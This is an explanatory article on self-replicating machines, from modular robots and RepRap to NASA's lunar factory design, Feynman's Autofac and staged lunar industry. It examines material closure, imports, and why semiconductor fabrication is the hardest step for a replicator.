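| Penrose's blocks | Wooden blocks | 2 | Depends on the shaking | Several, until the blocks run out | Adding the first pair, shaking |
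| Jacobson's trains | Carriages with circuits | 2 | Depends on which carriages pass | Several, until the sidings are full | Supplying carriages, track and power |
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | 1 | About 5 days | Up to 4 | Supplying fresh cells for each generation |
| Robotic budding, Zhang and colleagues | Motorised modules | 1 | Not reported | 1 | Steering the parent |
| Robot metabolism, Wyder and colleagues | Motorised rods | 1 | About 10 minutes | 1, with one rod missing | Controlling the rods |
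| MIT lattice robot, Smith and colleagues | Motorised modules | 3 | At least 42 minutes | 1 | Handing over modules, wiring up power |
| Molecubes, Zykov and colleagues | Motorised cubes | 1 | 2.5 minutes | 1 | Refilling two feeding points |
| Suthakorn's robot | Prefabricated subsystems | A few | 135 seconds | 1 | Setting up parts and stations |
| Moses's arm | Snap-together parts | 16 | No unaided copy | 0 unaided | Helping to complete the copy |
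| RepRap, Jones and colleagues | Plastic filament and bought parts | 1 plastic, many bought parts | About 60 hours of printing, plus assembly | At least 1 | All assembly and adjustment |

The machines that copied themselves most completely started from the most complex ready-made parts. Molecubes assembled a whole robot in minutes because each cube was already a working robot with one joint. Moses's arm had to assemble much simpler pieces of 16 types, and it could not finish without help. RepRap starts from plastic and makes between 13% and 70% of its parts, depending on the version and how parts are counted, but it assembles none of them.

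Good modules make the assembler's job easier in two ways. They reduce the number of different operations, since a robot with one type of part needs only one way to pick it up and attach it. They also correct small errors. Magnets pull a slightly misplaced module into line, so a cheap robot with poor aim can still build an accurate copy. However, a factory has to make the magnets and matching surfaces precisely before the experiment begins. A replicator that starts with plain metal or plastic has to provide that precision itself.

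### A mechanical replicator in simulation

*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) proposes a purely mechanical replicator, which exists only in computer simulation. It would need no electric motors or chips, which are the hardest parts for RepRap to make.

Lano's design has five types of block. Three are plain building material, filler that later dissolves, and blocks with ridges that identify other blocks by their grooves. The two active types are movers, which expand to push things, and gluers, which join neighbouring blocks. Lano designs six types of machine from these blocks. Two copy the instructions, which are a notched chain similar to RNA. The other four sort loose blocks, match them to the notches and assemble them in the right order. This follows von Neumann's division between a copier and a constructor. The active blocks come in variants, such as movers that push in different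 directions at different times, so Lano estimates that the system needs about 16 kinds of block in all. Four notch positions, each high or low, can distinguish 16 kinds.

The simulated world is much easier to build in than the real one. It has no gravity or viscosity, blocks never rotate, and glued blocks never come apart. Lano does not specify what the blocks would be made of or what would power them. The supply of blocks is essentially unlimited and includes the movers and gluers. These are ready-made actuators and tools, so the design still imports its most difficult parts.

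### Does assembling modules count as self-replication?

People who count machines that copy themselves from finished parts as self-replicating can point out that von Neumann's own machine started from such parts. Living things rarely start from raw minerals either. Jones and colleagues note that almost every species depends on others to survive and breed, and ask why engineers should insist on self-sufficiency when it is so rare in nature. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built the molecubes and later the Columbia robots, told The Engineer that self-replication is "a continuum", not a property that a machine either has or lacks. He and Bryant Adams proposed a measure that gives a lower score to a replicator that is very simple, makes imperfect copies, or needs a special environment or a lot of help.

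The case against is that the copying in these experiments is trivial compared with making the modules. The robot that completes its neighbour by plugging in a fuse is the extreme example. Chirikjian's group proposed a score that captures this objection. For a robot with n modules, the degree of self-replication is

D = n × (C<sub>min</sub> / C<sub>max</sub>) × (1 / C<sub>ave</sub>),

where C<sub>min</sub>, C<sub>max</sub> and C<sub>ave</sub> are the complexities of the simplest module, the most complex module and the average one. Splitting the same robot into twice as many modules, each half as complex, multiplies the score by four. A robot that only has to add a fuse scores almost zero, because the fuse is so much simpler than the rest. The score does not cover where the modules came from, so a robot could do well on it without making any parts.

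Molecubes are self-replicating machines if the definition does not restrict the feedstock, but assembling modules cannot by itself produce exponential growth. If a factory makes 1,000 cubes a day, they can form at most 250 new four-cube robots a day, however many robots are working. The population can keep doubling only if the supply of cubes also doubles, and the robots do nothing to increase that supply. RepRap printers are likewise limited by the supply of parts they cannot make. Jones and colleagues estimated the minimum number of machines in the world from sales of electronics kits, because the printers could not make their own electronics.

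## What would a factory need to copy itself from raw materials?

A factory that starts from rock needs no supplied modules, but it must do all the work that module makers would otherwise do. In 1980, a NASA team designed such a factory for the Moon and estimated the weight and power of each part, so the design shows what each step would involve.

The design begins with a 100-tonne seed, roughly the combined payload of four Apollo missions. After a year of unpacking, the seed would form a disc 120 metres across and start producing 100 tonnes of its own machinery per working year, or about 11.5 kilograms an hour. Freitas and Gilbreath allow two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop during the two-week lunar night. A factory that copies itself in one working year would therefore double every two calendar years.

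| Part of the seed | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Separates minerals, extracts elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | Generates electricity | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Mobile robots | Assemble and repair machines | 4 |
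| Central computer | Controls the factory | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and vehicles | Store and move parts | 2 |
| Radio beacons | Show mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Assembly robots | Put parts together | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

Freitas and Gilbreath call these figures crude. The target of 100 tonnes lies within the estimated range, but the estimate for parts fabrication alone varies by a factor of about 150. The total also leaves out the equipment for making electronics, which the team put at 3 tonnes in the main chapter and 7 tonnes in an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility).

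### Digging, separating and melting

Mining is the easiest step. Robots similar to front loaders would scrape up soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to hoppers. They would return the waste as landfill, and the factory could later expand over it.

Ore separation is harder, because lunar soil contains many minerals mixed together. The team proposed electrophoresis, in which an electric field moves grains through a liquid at speeds that depend on their surface charge. Hydrofluoric acid would then break down the minerals so that later steps could extract the metals. An acid plant like this stops shrinking in proportion to its output below about one tonne. The seed has two of these plants, at 1.25 tonnes each, so a much smaller seed would need a different process.

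The amount of soil the factory has to process depends on which elements it uses. For each element,

R = O / (E × I),

where R is the mass of soil needed per kilogram of factory, O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant manages to extract. The team assumed that E was 93% for every element. Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 6.8% aluminium, so a factory that was half aluminium would need about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply it. The same soil has only 14 parts per million of copper. If just 1% of the factory were copper, it would need about 750 kilograms. The plant can extract every element from the same soil, so the element with the highest R sets the total.

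The amount of soil required is a strong reason to use few elements. The team's factory uses 18 and needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tonnes per copy. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need almost 300,000 tonnes. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the mass, so most of the soil is needed for the remainder. Freitas and Zachary conclude that importing the remainder may be cheaper.

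Smelters on Earth usually remove the oxygen from ore by heating it with carbon or hydrogen. The lunar factory would instead get most of its metals from the acid process, but it would still have to melt them for casting. It would need at least three furnaces, for iron, aluminium and basalt (a common volcanic rock). Each would run on about 30 kilowatts of sunlight from a mirror 6 metres across.

The lunar design lines its furnaces with aluminium oxide, which the chemical plant makes anyway. Steel balls in a rotating mill grind the oxide into a powder with grains no larger than a thousandth of a millimetre, and magnets remove the iron that rubs off the balls. The powder is mixed with water and poured into a plaster mould, which absorbs the water, and a kiln fires the piece that remains. The kiln needs a lining too, so the first one must arrive with the seed. After that, the factory has to make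 linings faster than it wears them out. Lunar soil is 3% titanium, but the factory could not cast titanium parts because the molten metal attacks every lining the team knew of.

### Casting, machining and moving parts

The seed would contain about a million parts of a thousand kinds, if the average part weighs 100 grams. One robot would make plaster moulds for nearly all of them, mostly by pressing sample parts into the plaster. To finish in a year, it would have to make a mould about every 31 seconds. The factory would fill the moulds with molten aluminium, then break them up and turn them back into plaster. Plaster can't withstand molten iron or basalt, so iron parts need ceramic moulds and basalt parts need iron ones.

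Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 millimetres on small parts, but the error grows to about 2 millimetres over a metre. The team expected a tenth of the parts to need further work with a carbon dioxide laser. On Earth, a jet of oxygen makes the metal burn as the laser cuts it, which supplies up to 80% of the energy. Cutting in a vacuum could therefore take five times as much laser power.

An ordinary machine shop does this work with cutting tools. William Bradley, a consultant to NASA in 1980, asked whether such a shop could copy itself, and Freitas and Merkle reproduce much of his report. A lathe cuts round parts, a jig borer drills accurately placed holes, and a milling machine cuts flat surfaces and grooves. Bradley thought these machines could make one another's parts if skilled operators ran them. The shop could also make its own cutting tools by shaping them from soft carbon steel,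 hardening them in a small furnace and grinding them sharp. It would import steel bars and plates, abrasives, electric motors and the furnace's heating equipment. Bradley called furnace linings "a special problem" and suggested that some versions of the shop could do without a foundry.

The factory would probably import its ball bearings, but it could use two other kinds of bearing that need no hardened balls. A plain sleeve is easy to make but has more friction than a ball bearing. A shaft can also turn on a film of pressurised oil, which requires a pump, seals and a supply of oil.

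An electric motor needs a magnetic core, coils of insulated wire, a shaft and bearings. Lunar soil has plenty of iron for the core. Aluminium can replace copper in the coils, but it conducts only about 60% as well, so the wire has to be thicker. To make wire, the lunar factory would condense aluminium vapour on smooth plaster plates, cut the resulting sheets into narrow strips with the laser, and wrap the strips in fibre spun from molten basalt. The engineer Alex Ellery wants to 3D-print electronics and whole motors from lunar materials. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he calls his attempts preliminary but concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach.

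The factory also has to measure its parts, or they will not fit together. If each copy checked its gauges only against its parent's, small errors could build up over generations. A laser avoids this because the wavelength of its light gives every copy the same standard of length. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* notes that lasers can measure to a thousandth of a millimetre.

The team compared casting, vapour deposition, fibre spinning and laser cutting with a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes, gaskets and hoses, but did not prove that these four processes could make every part. It is hard to see how any of them could make a flexible hose. A full check would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, even for a simpler factory.

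### Assembly, repair and power

Robots would assemble the finished parts and inspect the result. Mobile robots would then carry it to the edge of the factory and install it. They would also do the repairs, so repairs would take both robot time and parts away from growth. If a tenth of the output went to replacing worn parts, the factory would grow by 90 tonnes in a working year instead of 100.

The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of electricity, mostly for the chemical plant. This power comes from a roof of solar cells, which has to grow with the factory. A power source built by the factory may be much heavier than an imported one. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, considers engines that would turn heat into power for a space colony. A turbine driven by potassium vapour weighs 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt but would have to come from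 Earth. A Stirling engine, which uses an external heat source to expand a sealed gas, is much simpler to make but weighs 18 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. A colony that made its own engines would import less but have to build more mass for each copy.

### A factory in the desert

In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating system for deserts on Earth. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes a future New Mexico where solar panels cover the ground for hundreds of miles and small robots move between them on ceramic tracks. The robots, called auxons, are 10 to 30 centimetres long. Some dig up soil, some carry it to ovens, some make parts and solar panels, and others assemble them. Lackner and Wendt expected the population to double every three to six months, four to eight times as fast as the lunar factory.

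Lackner and Wendt's chemistry relies on the ten most common elements in desert soil. Ovens would separate these elements using carbon at up to 2,300 °C. The process uses chemicals made of the same ten elements, so the factory could replace any that leak away with material from the soil and air. However, Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots, sensors or chip plant would be made of, and so did not show that ten elements were enough. The hot ovens would also be prone to leaking hydrogen, which can explode in air.

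### Closure, and why the parts list grows

A factory may supply all of one thing it needs but little of another, so designers consider closure separately for parts, matter, energy and information. A lunar factory could make all its own parts, obtain all its materials and generate all its power, but still lack information closure because people controlled it from Earth.

Freitas and Merkle argue that complete information closure must be possible because computer viruses copy themselves without help. This is weak evidence for factories, because a virus only has to copy a file on a computer that already works, while a factory's software also has to deal with jammed machines and cracked castings.

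The factory must make every kind of part it needs, and make enough of each fast enough. If each copy needs 1,000 bearings and the factory can make only 900 in a year, it can't copy itself in a year.

Making one part in-house can create a need for others. Suppose a factory has to import wire, so its designers add a machine that makes wire by pulling metal rods through a hole in a very hard block, called a die. The factory now needs dies, which wear out. Dies are too hard for a lathe to cut, so the designers add a machine that shapes them with electric sparks. That machine needs electrodes, an insulating liquid, a pump and a power supply, and the pump needs seals.

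Say that a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each one requires m new kinds on average. Each of those requires m more, and so on, so the full list has

N + Nm + Nm<sup>2</sup> + … = N / (1 − m)

kinds of part, provided that m is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds to begin with, the list grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5, to 10,000 if m is 0.9 and to 100,000 if m is 0.99. In practice m should fall as the list grows, because a new machine will mostly use bolts, shafts and motors that are already on it.

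### What 96% closure leaves out

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. The 1,023 new copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports, about 41 times the mass of the original factory. Half of that is for the last doubling, and the next one would need another 4,096 tonnes.

The range of 90% to 96% that Freitas and Gilbreath quote comes from earlier studies of space factories that made products such as solar cells but did not copy themselves. It therefore does not show what a self-copying factory could achieve.

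Closure by mass is a sensible measure when transport is the main expense, as it is for a factory on the Moon. At 96% closure, a builder has to launch only 4% of each copy's mass. But a factory can reach a high figure by making its heavy, simple parts and importing the light, complicated ones. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's remark that a factory needs many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. Importing the chips barely lowers closure by mass, while making them would add a great deal of machinery.

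Closure by value can be much lower than closure by mass. Suppose the 96 tonnes of parts the factory makes would cost $10 a kilogram to buy, and the 4 tonnes it imports cost $1,000 a kilogram. The parts it makes for each copy are then worth $960,000 and the imports $4 million, so the factory supplies 96% of the copy's mass but only 19% of its value.

### Feynman's one-metre workshop

Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller replicator in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His Autofac is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall operates a lathe, a milling machine, a tool grinder, a hardening oven and machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet metal. Attachments wind motors and make ball bearings. To copy itself, the Autofac takes in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, builds a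 second shed beside the first and fills it with tools.

Feynman thinks AI has only recently made this feasible. A model that processes both images and text would run the robot from a distant data centre, while existing software would plan the project and calculate the path of each cutting tool. When the model couldn't solve a problem, it would send a request for help to a person, and the answer would then be available to every Autofac.

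Feynman estimates the copying time from the price of machine tools. If he subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size and so finish their work in a fifth of the time, and it never rests, which makes it four times as fast again. On the other hand, he assumes that the robot is half as fast as a person. The result is

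1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year,

or about five weeks. The last factor is a guess. If the robot took ten times as long as a person instead of twice as long, each copy would take six months. An Autofac also draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so a five-week copy would use about 2,600 kilowatt-hours.

Feynman expects the materials for an Autofac to be, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. He estimated these shares from the materials the American economy uses, not from a parts list. He plans to supply the steel locally and import the rest as a "starter pack" of about a kilogram. But 8% of a 60-kilogram package is 4.8 kilograms, of which 3.6 kilograms are lubricant and cutting fluid. One kilogram roughly covers the other 2% but not the fluids. For the billion Autofacs he imagines on Baffin Island, in the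 Canadian Arctic, including the fluids would raise imports from about 1 million tonnes to about 5 million.

The steel supply also makes the smallest self-sufficient unit much larger than a shed. Feynman guesses that a steelworks would have to melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, because smaller batches lose heat too quickly. One such steelworks could supply about 15,000 Autofacs.

Readers who commented on the proposal objected that most of the effort goes into making the imports. One argued that the imports should be measured by their price or by how many people it takes to make them. Feynman agreed that they are worth far more per kilogram than steel, and his plan depends on them becoming much cheaper. Another reader listed things an Autofac would need but could not make, including circuit boards, plastics, furnace linings and dies for drawing wire.

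That reader had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robots could often run for six hours or more without help, but people still had to change the cutting tools once or twice a shift, spend up to an hour getting the sizes right again, and clear tangles of metal shavings, sometimes every 15 minutes. A speck of dirt on a part could cause a false measurement and ruin the next one or two parts. The reader estimated that excellent engineers would need 100 to 1,000 person-years to develop a system that could make almost any metal part.

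Feynman replied that a two-armed robot could do these jobs, and that each problem would need solving only once because all the Autofacs would share the solution. But if the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, the number of new problems per machine has to halve at least that often, or the Autofacs will need more and more human help. He called this "a hope and only a hope".

### A metallurgist's objections

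*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) argues that writers on self-replicating spacecraft pay too little attention to materials. Peter Marinko, who has worked in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, thinks that turning rock into usable material is harder than propulsion or AI. For example, furnace linings have to be made in a furnace, so a new industry needs a lined furnace before it can make its first lining. He knows of no study that has worked out the whole production loop in detail, including the quantities that flow through each step.

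The NASA team described how to make linings, so it did not entirely overlook the problem. Marinko wants a complete account of inputs and outputs, including losses. The hydrofluoric acid in the lunar factory shows why this matters. The soil contains 174 grams of fluorine per tonne, of which the plant might recover about 160. If treating a tonne of soil lost more than 160 grams, the factory would run out of acid. It would also have to save some of the fluorine it recovered to stock each new factory.

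Electrical insulation is another of his examples. Nearly all insulation on Earth is plastic or a similar carbon compound, mostly made from oil. Glass fibre and ceramics can replace it, but they are heavier, more brittle and harder to apply to fine wire. The basalt-wrapped wire in the NASA design would have these drawbacks, but the team had little choice because it expected the factory to get only about 400 kilograms of carbon a year from the soil.

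Several of the objections apply only in space. Ore plants on Earth often separate minerals by letting heavy grains sink in water, which is impossible on an asteroid with almost no gravity and no liquid water. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity, so grains do sink there, but the water would have to stay in sealed tanks. A factory in space has to recycle nearly all its chemicals, whereas one on Earth can take in air and water, release some waste and buy more acid. Marinko also doubts that machines could survive voyages of tens of thousands of years between the stars.

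A factory needs linings, insulation, bearings and chips wherever it is. On Earth it can buy them, but then it depends on other factories expanding along with it. If it makes them itself, it needs the same extra machines as a factory in space, although carbon is much easier to get on Earth, from oil, plants and air.

Some readers of Marinko's article thought the problems in space could be solved. They suggested collecting metallic iron from asteroids with magnets, spinning the equipment to create artificial gravity, and making plastics from the carbon compounds in some asteroids. One reported that a chemist who had worked on refining metals in space, including the linings, thought the methods could be developed in a decade or two. Another saw no difficulty in drawing up the detailed process plans Marinko had asked for, but did not provide any.

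### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting on the Moon with a few machines that could not copy themselves, rather than landing a complete self-copying factory. These machines would use local materials to make heavier, cruder ones, with electronics from Earth. Each generation would make a better one and import a smaller share of its parts. This would avoid the problem of the first furnace, because the first furnaces would arrive with linings already installed and the colony could learn to make linings while it still had help from Earth.

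The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would control the robots until they could work by themselves.

| Generation | Weight of a machine, compared with the first generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells |
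| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 | Only crude components, from 2.5 | Plastics and rubber |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% | Circuit boards, larger chemical plants |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | Machines for making chips |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | Chips |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | All necessary materials |

Metzger and colleagues tested the plan in a spreadsheet, mostly with two-year generations. In a slow version, landing 12 tonnes in all yields 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In a fast version, landing 41 tonnes yields as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If the colony could never make its own chips, the mass of imports would grow exponentially in the fast version, as it does for the factory with 96% closure.

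The results depend heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, a 300-kilogram printer needs 3,000 hours to print its own weight, or 7,500 hours if poor alloys make the copy two and a half times as heavy. Each generation could then take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues would instead print moulds and cast parts in them, which they expect to reach 1 kilogram an hour. The colony would end up less than a tenth as large if sunlight powered the solar cells 40% of the time instead of 70%.

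Starting in stages is a good answer to the problem of the first furnace, but it does not show that the later stages would work. The shares of electronics in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into their model, not results. The model also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the people who control the robots. The hardest step in the model is going from circuit boards to machines for making chips. Metzger and colleagues expect better robots to handle this within a few decades.

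Shubov goes further and drops the requirement that the factory be autonomous. People would run his "guided" factory, so its workforce would have to grow with it. The factory would make most of its own parts but import the most complicated machines. He thinks designing just the equipment to shape and assemble parts could take hundreds of thousands of person-years.

Design work on this scale is one reason to keep a replicator small and simple. A reader of Feynman's proposal argued that this reason would mostly disappear if AI could do the work of both engineers and machinists. Builders could then start with a much larger and more varied set of factories, using specialised machines, better alloys and harder cutting tools. Feynman replied that he had chosen a small workshop mainly because it could copy itself faster.

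## Why are computer chips the hardest part to make?

Designers of self-replicating factories usually plan to import their computer chips. A chip weighs a few grams at most, but making the most advanced ones requires a lithography machine of about 180 tons, heavier than the whole 100-tonne factory the NASA team wanted to land on the Moon. A leading fab has many of these machines and hundreds of other kinds of equipment. All of these machines contain chips, so a fab needs chips before it can make any.

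### From quartz to a finished processor

A chip is a thin piece of silicon crystal covered with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. To make the silicon, an arc furnace heats quartz with carbon to about 2,000 °C, and the carbon removes the oxygen. The resulting silicon is about 99% pure, which is good enough for alloys but not for chips. A chemical plant therefore reacts it with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C, and distils this many times. When the purified vapour flows over hot rods with hydrogen, it deposits silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion.

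The next machine melts this silicon in a crucible, dips a seed crystal into it, and slowly pulls the seed out while turning it. The melt freezes onto the seed in the same atomic pattern and forms a single crystal up to 30 centimetres across and more than a metre long. Molten silicon dissolves a little of the crucible, so the crucible has to be made of extremely pure quartz. Most of the world's supply of such quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Saws then slice the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick.

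The fab builds transistors and wiring on the wafer in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist from a master copy called a mask. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever it is no longer covered. To make the transistors, the fab also dopes the silicon by firing in atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, that change how it conducts. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Including cleaning and measuring, a wafer passes through more than a thousand steps in about three months.

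Finally, a tester checks each chip, a saw separates them, and a packaging line connects the good ones to contacts that fit a circuit board. An AI processor's package also holds stacks of fast memory, because fetching data from further away would leave the processor waiting.

The table lists the companies that supply most of the world's advanced fabs.

| Step | Special machine or material | Main suppliers |
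|---|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | Silicon pure enough for chips | Wacker, Hemlock, Tokuyama |
| Growing crystals | Pure quartz for crucibles | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp |
| Cutting wafers | 30-centimetre wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron |
| Depositing films | Deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Coating with photoresist | Coating machines | Tokyo Electron |
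| Making masks | Blank masks for the finest patterns | Hoya, AGC |
| Lithography | Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML |
| Etching | Plasma etchers | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Doping | Ion implanters | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Testing | Automatic testers | Advantest, Teradyne |
| Packaging | Insulating film for the base | Ajinomoto |
| Memory for AI processors | Stacked memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

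The consultancy Deloitte expects that governments could restrict trade in several of these items, including etching machines, optics and masks, as well as in special gases and minerals such as gallium and germanium. The small number of suppliers suggests that learning to make these things takes a long time, since the profits would otherwise have attracted more competitors, but it does not prove that nobody else could learn.

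### The lithography machine

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced chips are printed with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the light comes from tiny droplets of tin, which a laser hits 60,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

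Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors from more than 100 precisely controlled layers, but each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left. To make up for this loss, the machine needs a very powerful laser, which comes from another German company, Trumpf.

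An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and many of them depend on specialised suppliers of their own. The company shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer who develops AI for a fab says each machine costs about $300 million. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab.

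Other companies and governments are looking for alternatives. Canon sells a machine that presses the pattern into the photoresist like a stamp and delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

### The cost of a fab, and why it is hard to copy

A leading fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to the Samsung engineer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Most of the money goes on the machines inside. The building itself is also difficult to construct, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Each cubic foot of air must contain no more than 10 to 100 particles that are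 half a micrometre (a two-thousandth of a millimetre) or larger.

A new fab has to reach a good yield (the share of its chips that work). If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips will work. At 99.99% per step, the yield is 90%.

Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

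Y = e<sup>−DA</sup>,

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, an AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45%, while a simple control chip of 0.1 square centimetres has a yield of 99%. With 20 times as many defects, 82% of the control chips would still work, but only about one AI processor in nine million. Manufacturers improve on these odds by designing large processors so that they can switch off faulty sections. Still, a crude fab could make useful small chips long before it could make large ones.

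The Samsung engineer argues that nobody can work out how to raise the yield from simulations alone. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Engineers have to run wafers, find out what went wrong, adjust the machines and try again, and each run can take months. The whole process has usually taken one or two years at the most advanced fabs.

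Much of what engineers learn this way never gets written down. Intel dealt with this by making each new fab match an existing one as closely as possible, even in details that had no known effect on the chips, because engineers might not know which details mattered. A replicator could use the same method, but only if it started from a working fab and could copy every machine in it.

Even rich countries depend on others for parts of the chip supply chain. In 2022 the United States had 10% of the world's fab capacity and none of its capacity for the most advanced chips, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The same study found that getting every component and skill from within one country would be "prohibitively expensive" and would probably cause the country to lose its technological lead. In 2021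 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The $1 trillion is for several complete supply chains, so one would cost less. However, the estimate leaves out running costs and assumes that all the necessary knowledge is available.

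### What electronics does a replicator need?

A replicator needs electronics to control its motors and to run the AI that decides what to do, and these jobs need very different chips.

To control a motor, a small processor reads a sensor, compares the reading with the target position, and adjusts the current, often thousands of times a second. The chips for this have changed little in decades. The early RepRap printers used microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip) that handled only eight bits at a time. Manufacturers still make most microcontrollers with older equipment that does not use EUV light. A robot also needs a camera, a radio, and power transistors to switch the motor current, and older fabs can make these too.

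Running a large AI model takes processors with tens of billions of transistors, but the processors don't have to be in the robot. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back. That delay is too long for stopping a gripper before it crushes a part, but short enough for choosing which part to pick up. Carl Feynman's Autofac, the one-metre workshop, would therefore run its AI in a distant data centre.

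The number of advanced processors needed depends on the AI's efficiency. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts a server with eight AI processors at $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. On that assumption, one server could run about 30 robots around the clock, at roughly $14,000 per robot. That is about half of the $30,000 he expects a mass-produced robot body to cost. If the AI needed ten times as much computing, each robot's share of the data centre would cost almost five times as much as its body.

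Electronics are a small part of a replicator's weight. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues for industry on the Moon, most machines contain 15 to 30 kilograms of electronics, which adds up to about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first 7.7-tonne set of equipment.

### Ways to manage without a modern fab

The simplest solution is to import the chips. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, Jensen (2023) simulates four robots that turn an asteroid into a space station in 12 years. Their spacecraft also carries several thousand circuit boards from Earth, around which the robots build the bodies of about 3,000 more robots. This works well for a project that ends when the station is finished, but if growth continued, the imports would have to grow with it.

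A replicator could also make older kinds of chip. Metzger and colleagues plan to build the Moon's first lithography machines around chips from Earth, and accept that the first chips made there would have fewer transistors in the same area than chips from Earth. Before making any chips, the colony would need dust-free laboratories. To build them, it would have to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the weight of everything in the first set.

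On Earth, older methods can produce AI processors as well as chips for motor control. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, without using EUV light. Its 2022 successor, the H100, does about three times as many operations a second and about 1.8 times as many per watt. An industry without EUV machines could therefore match a data centre full of H100s by using about three times as many processors and about 80% more electricity. Some of the H100's advantage comes from better design, so newer designs made with the older process might outperform the A100.

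Small fabs would make each copy cheaper, but they make very few chips. Japan's Minimal Fab uses machines about 30 centimetres wide and wafers about 1.25 centimetres across. A standard wafer has 576 times the area, so each pass through a large fab produces far more chips. Minimal Fab's wafers travel in sealed containers, so the system doesn't need a cleanroom. Researchers have used it to make working transistors and simple circuits. The American company Atomic Semi also wants to build small, fast fabs. One of its founders, Sam Zeloof, had already made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. Its smallest features were about 10 micrometres, similar to those on commercial chips in 1971. In both cases the fab still depends on other factories for its machines, wafers and chemicals.

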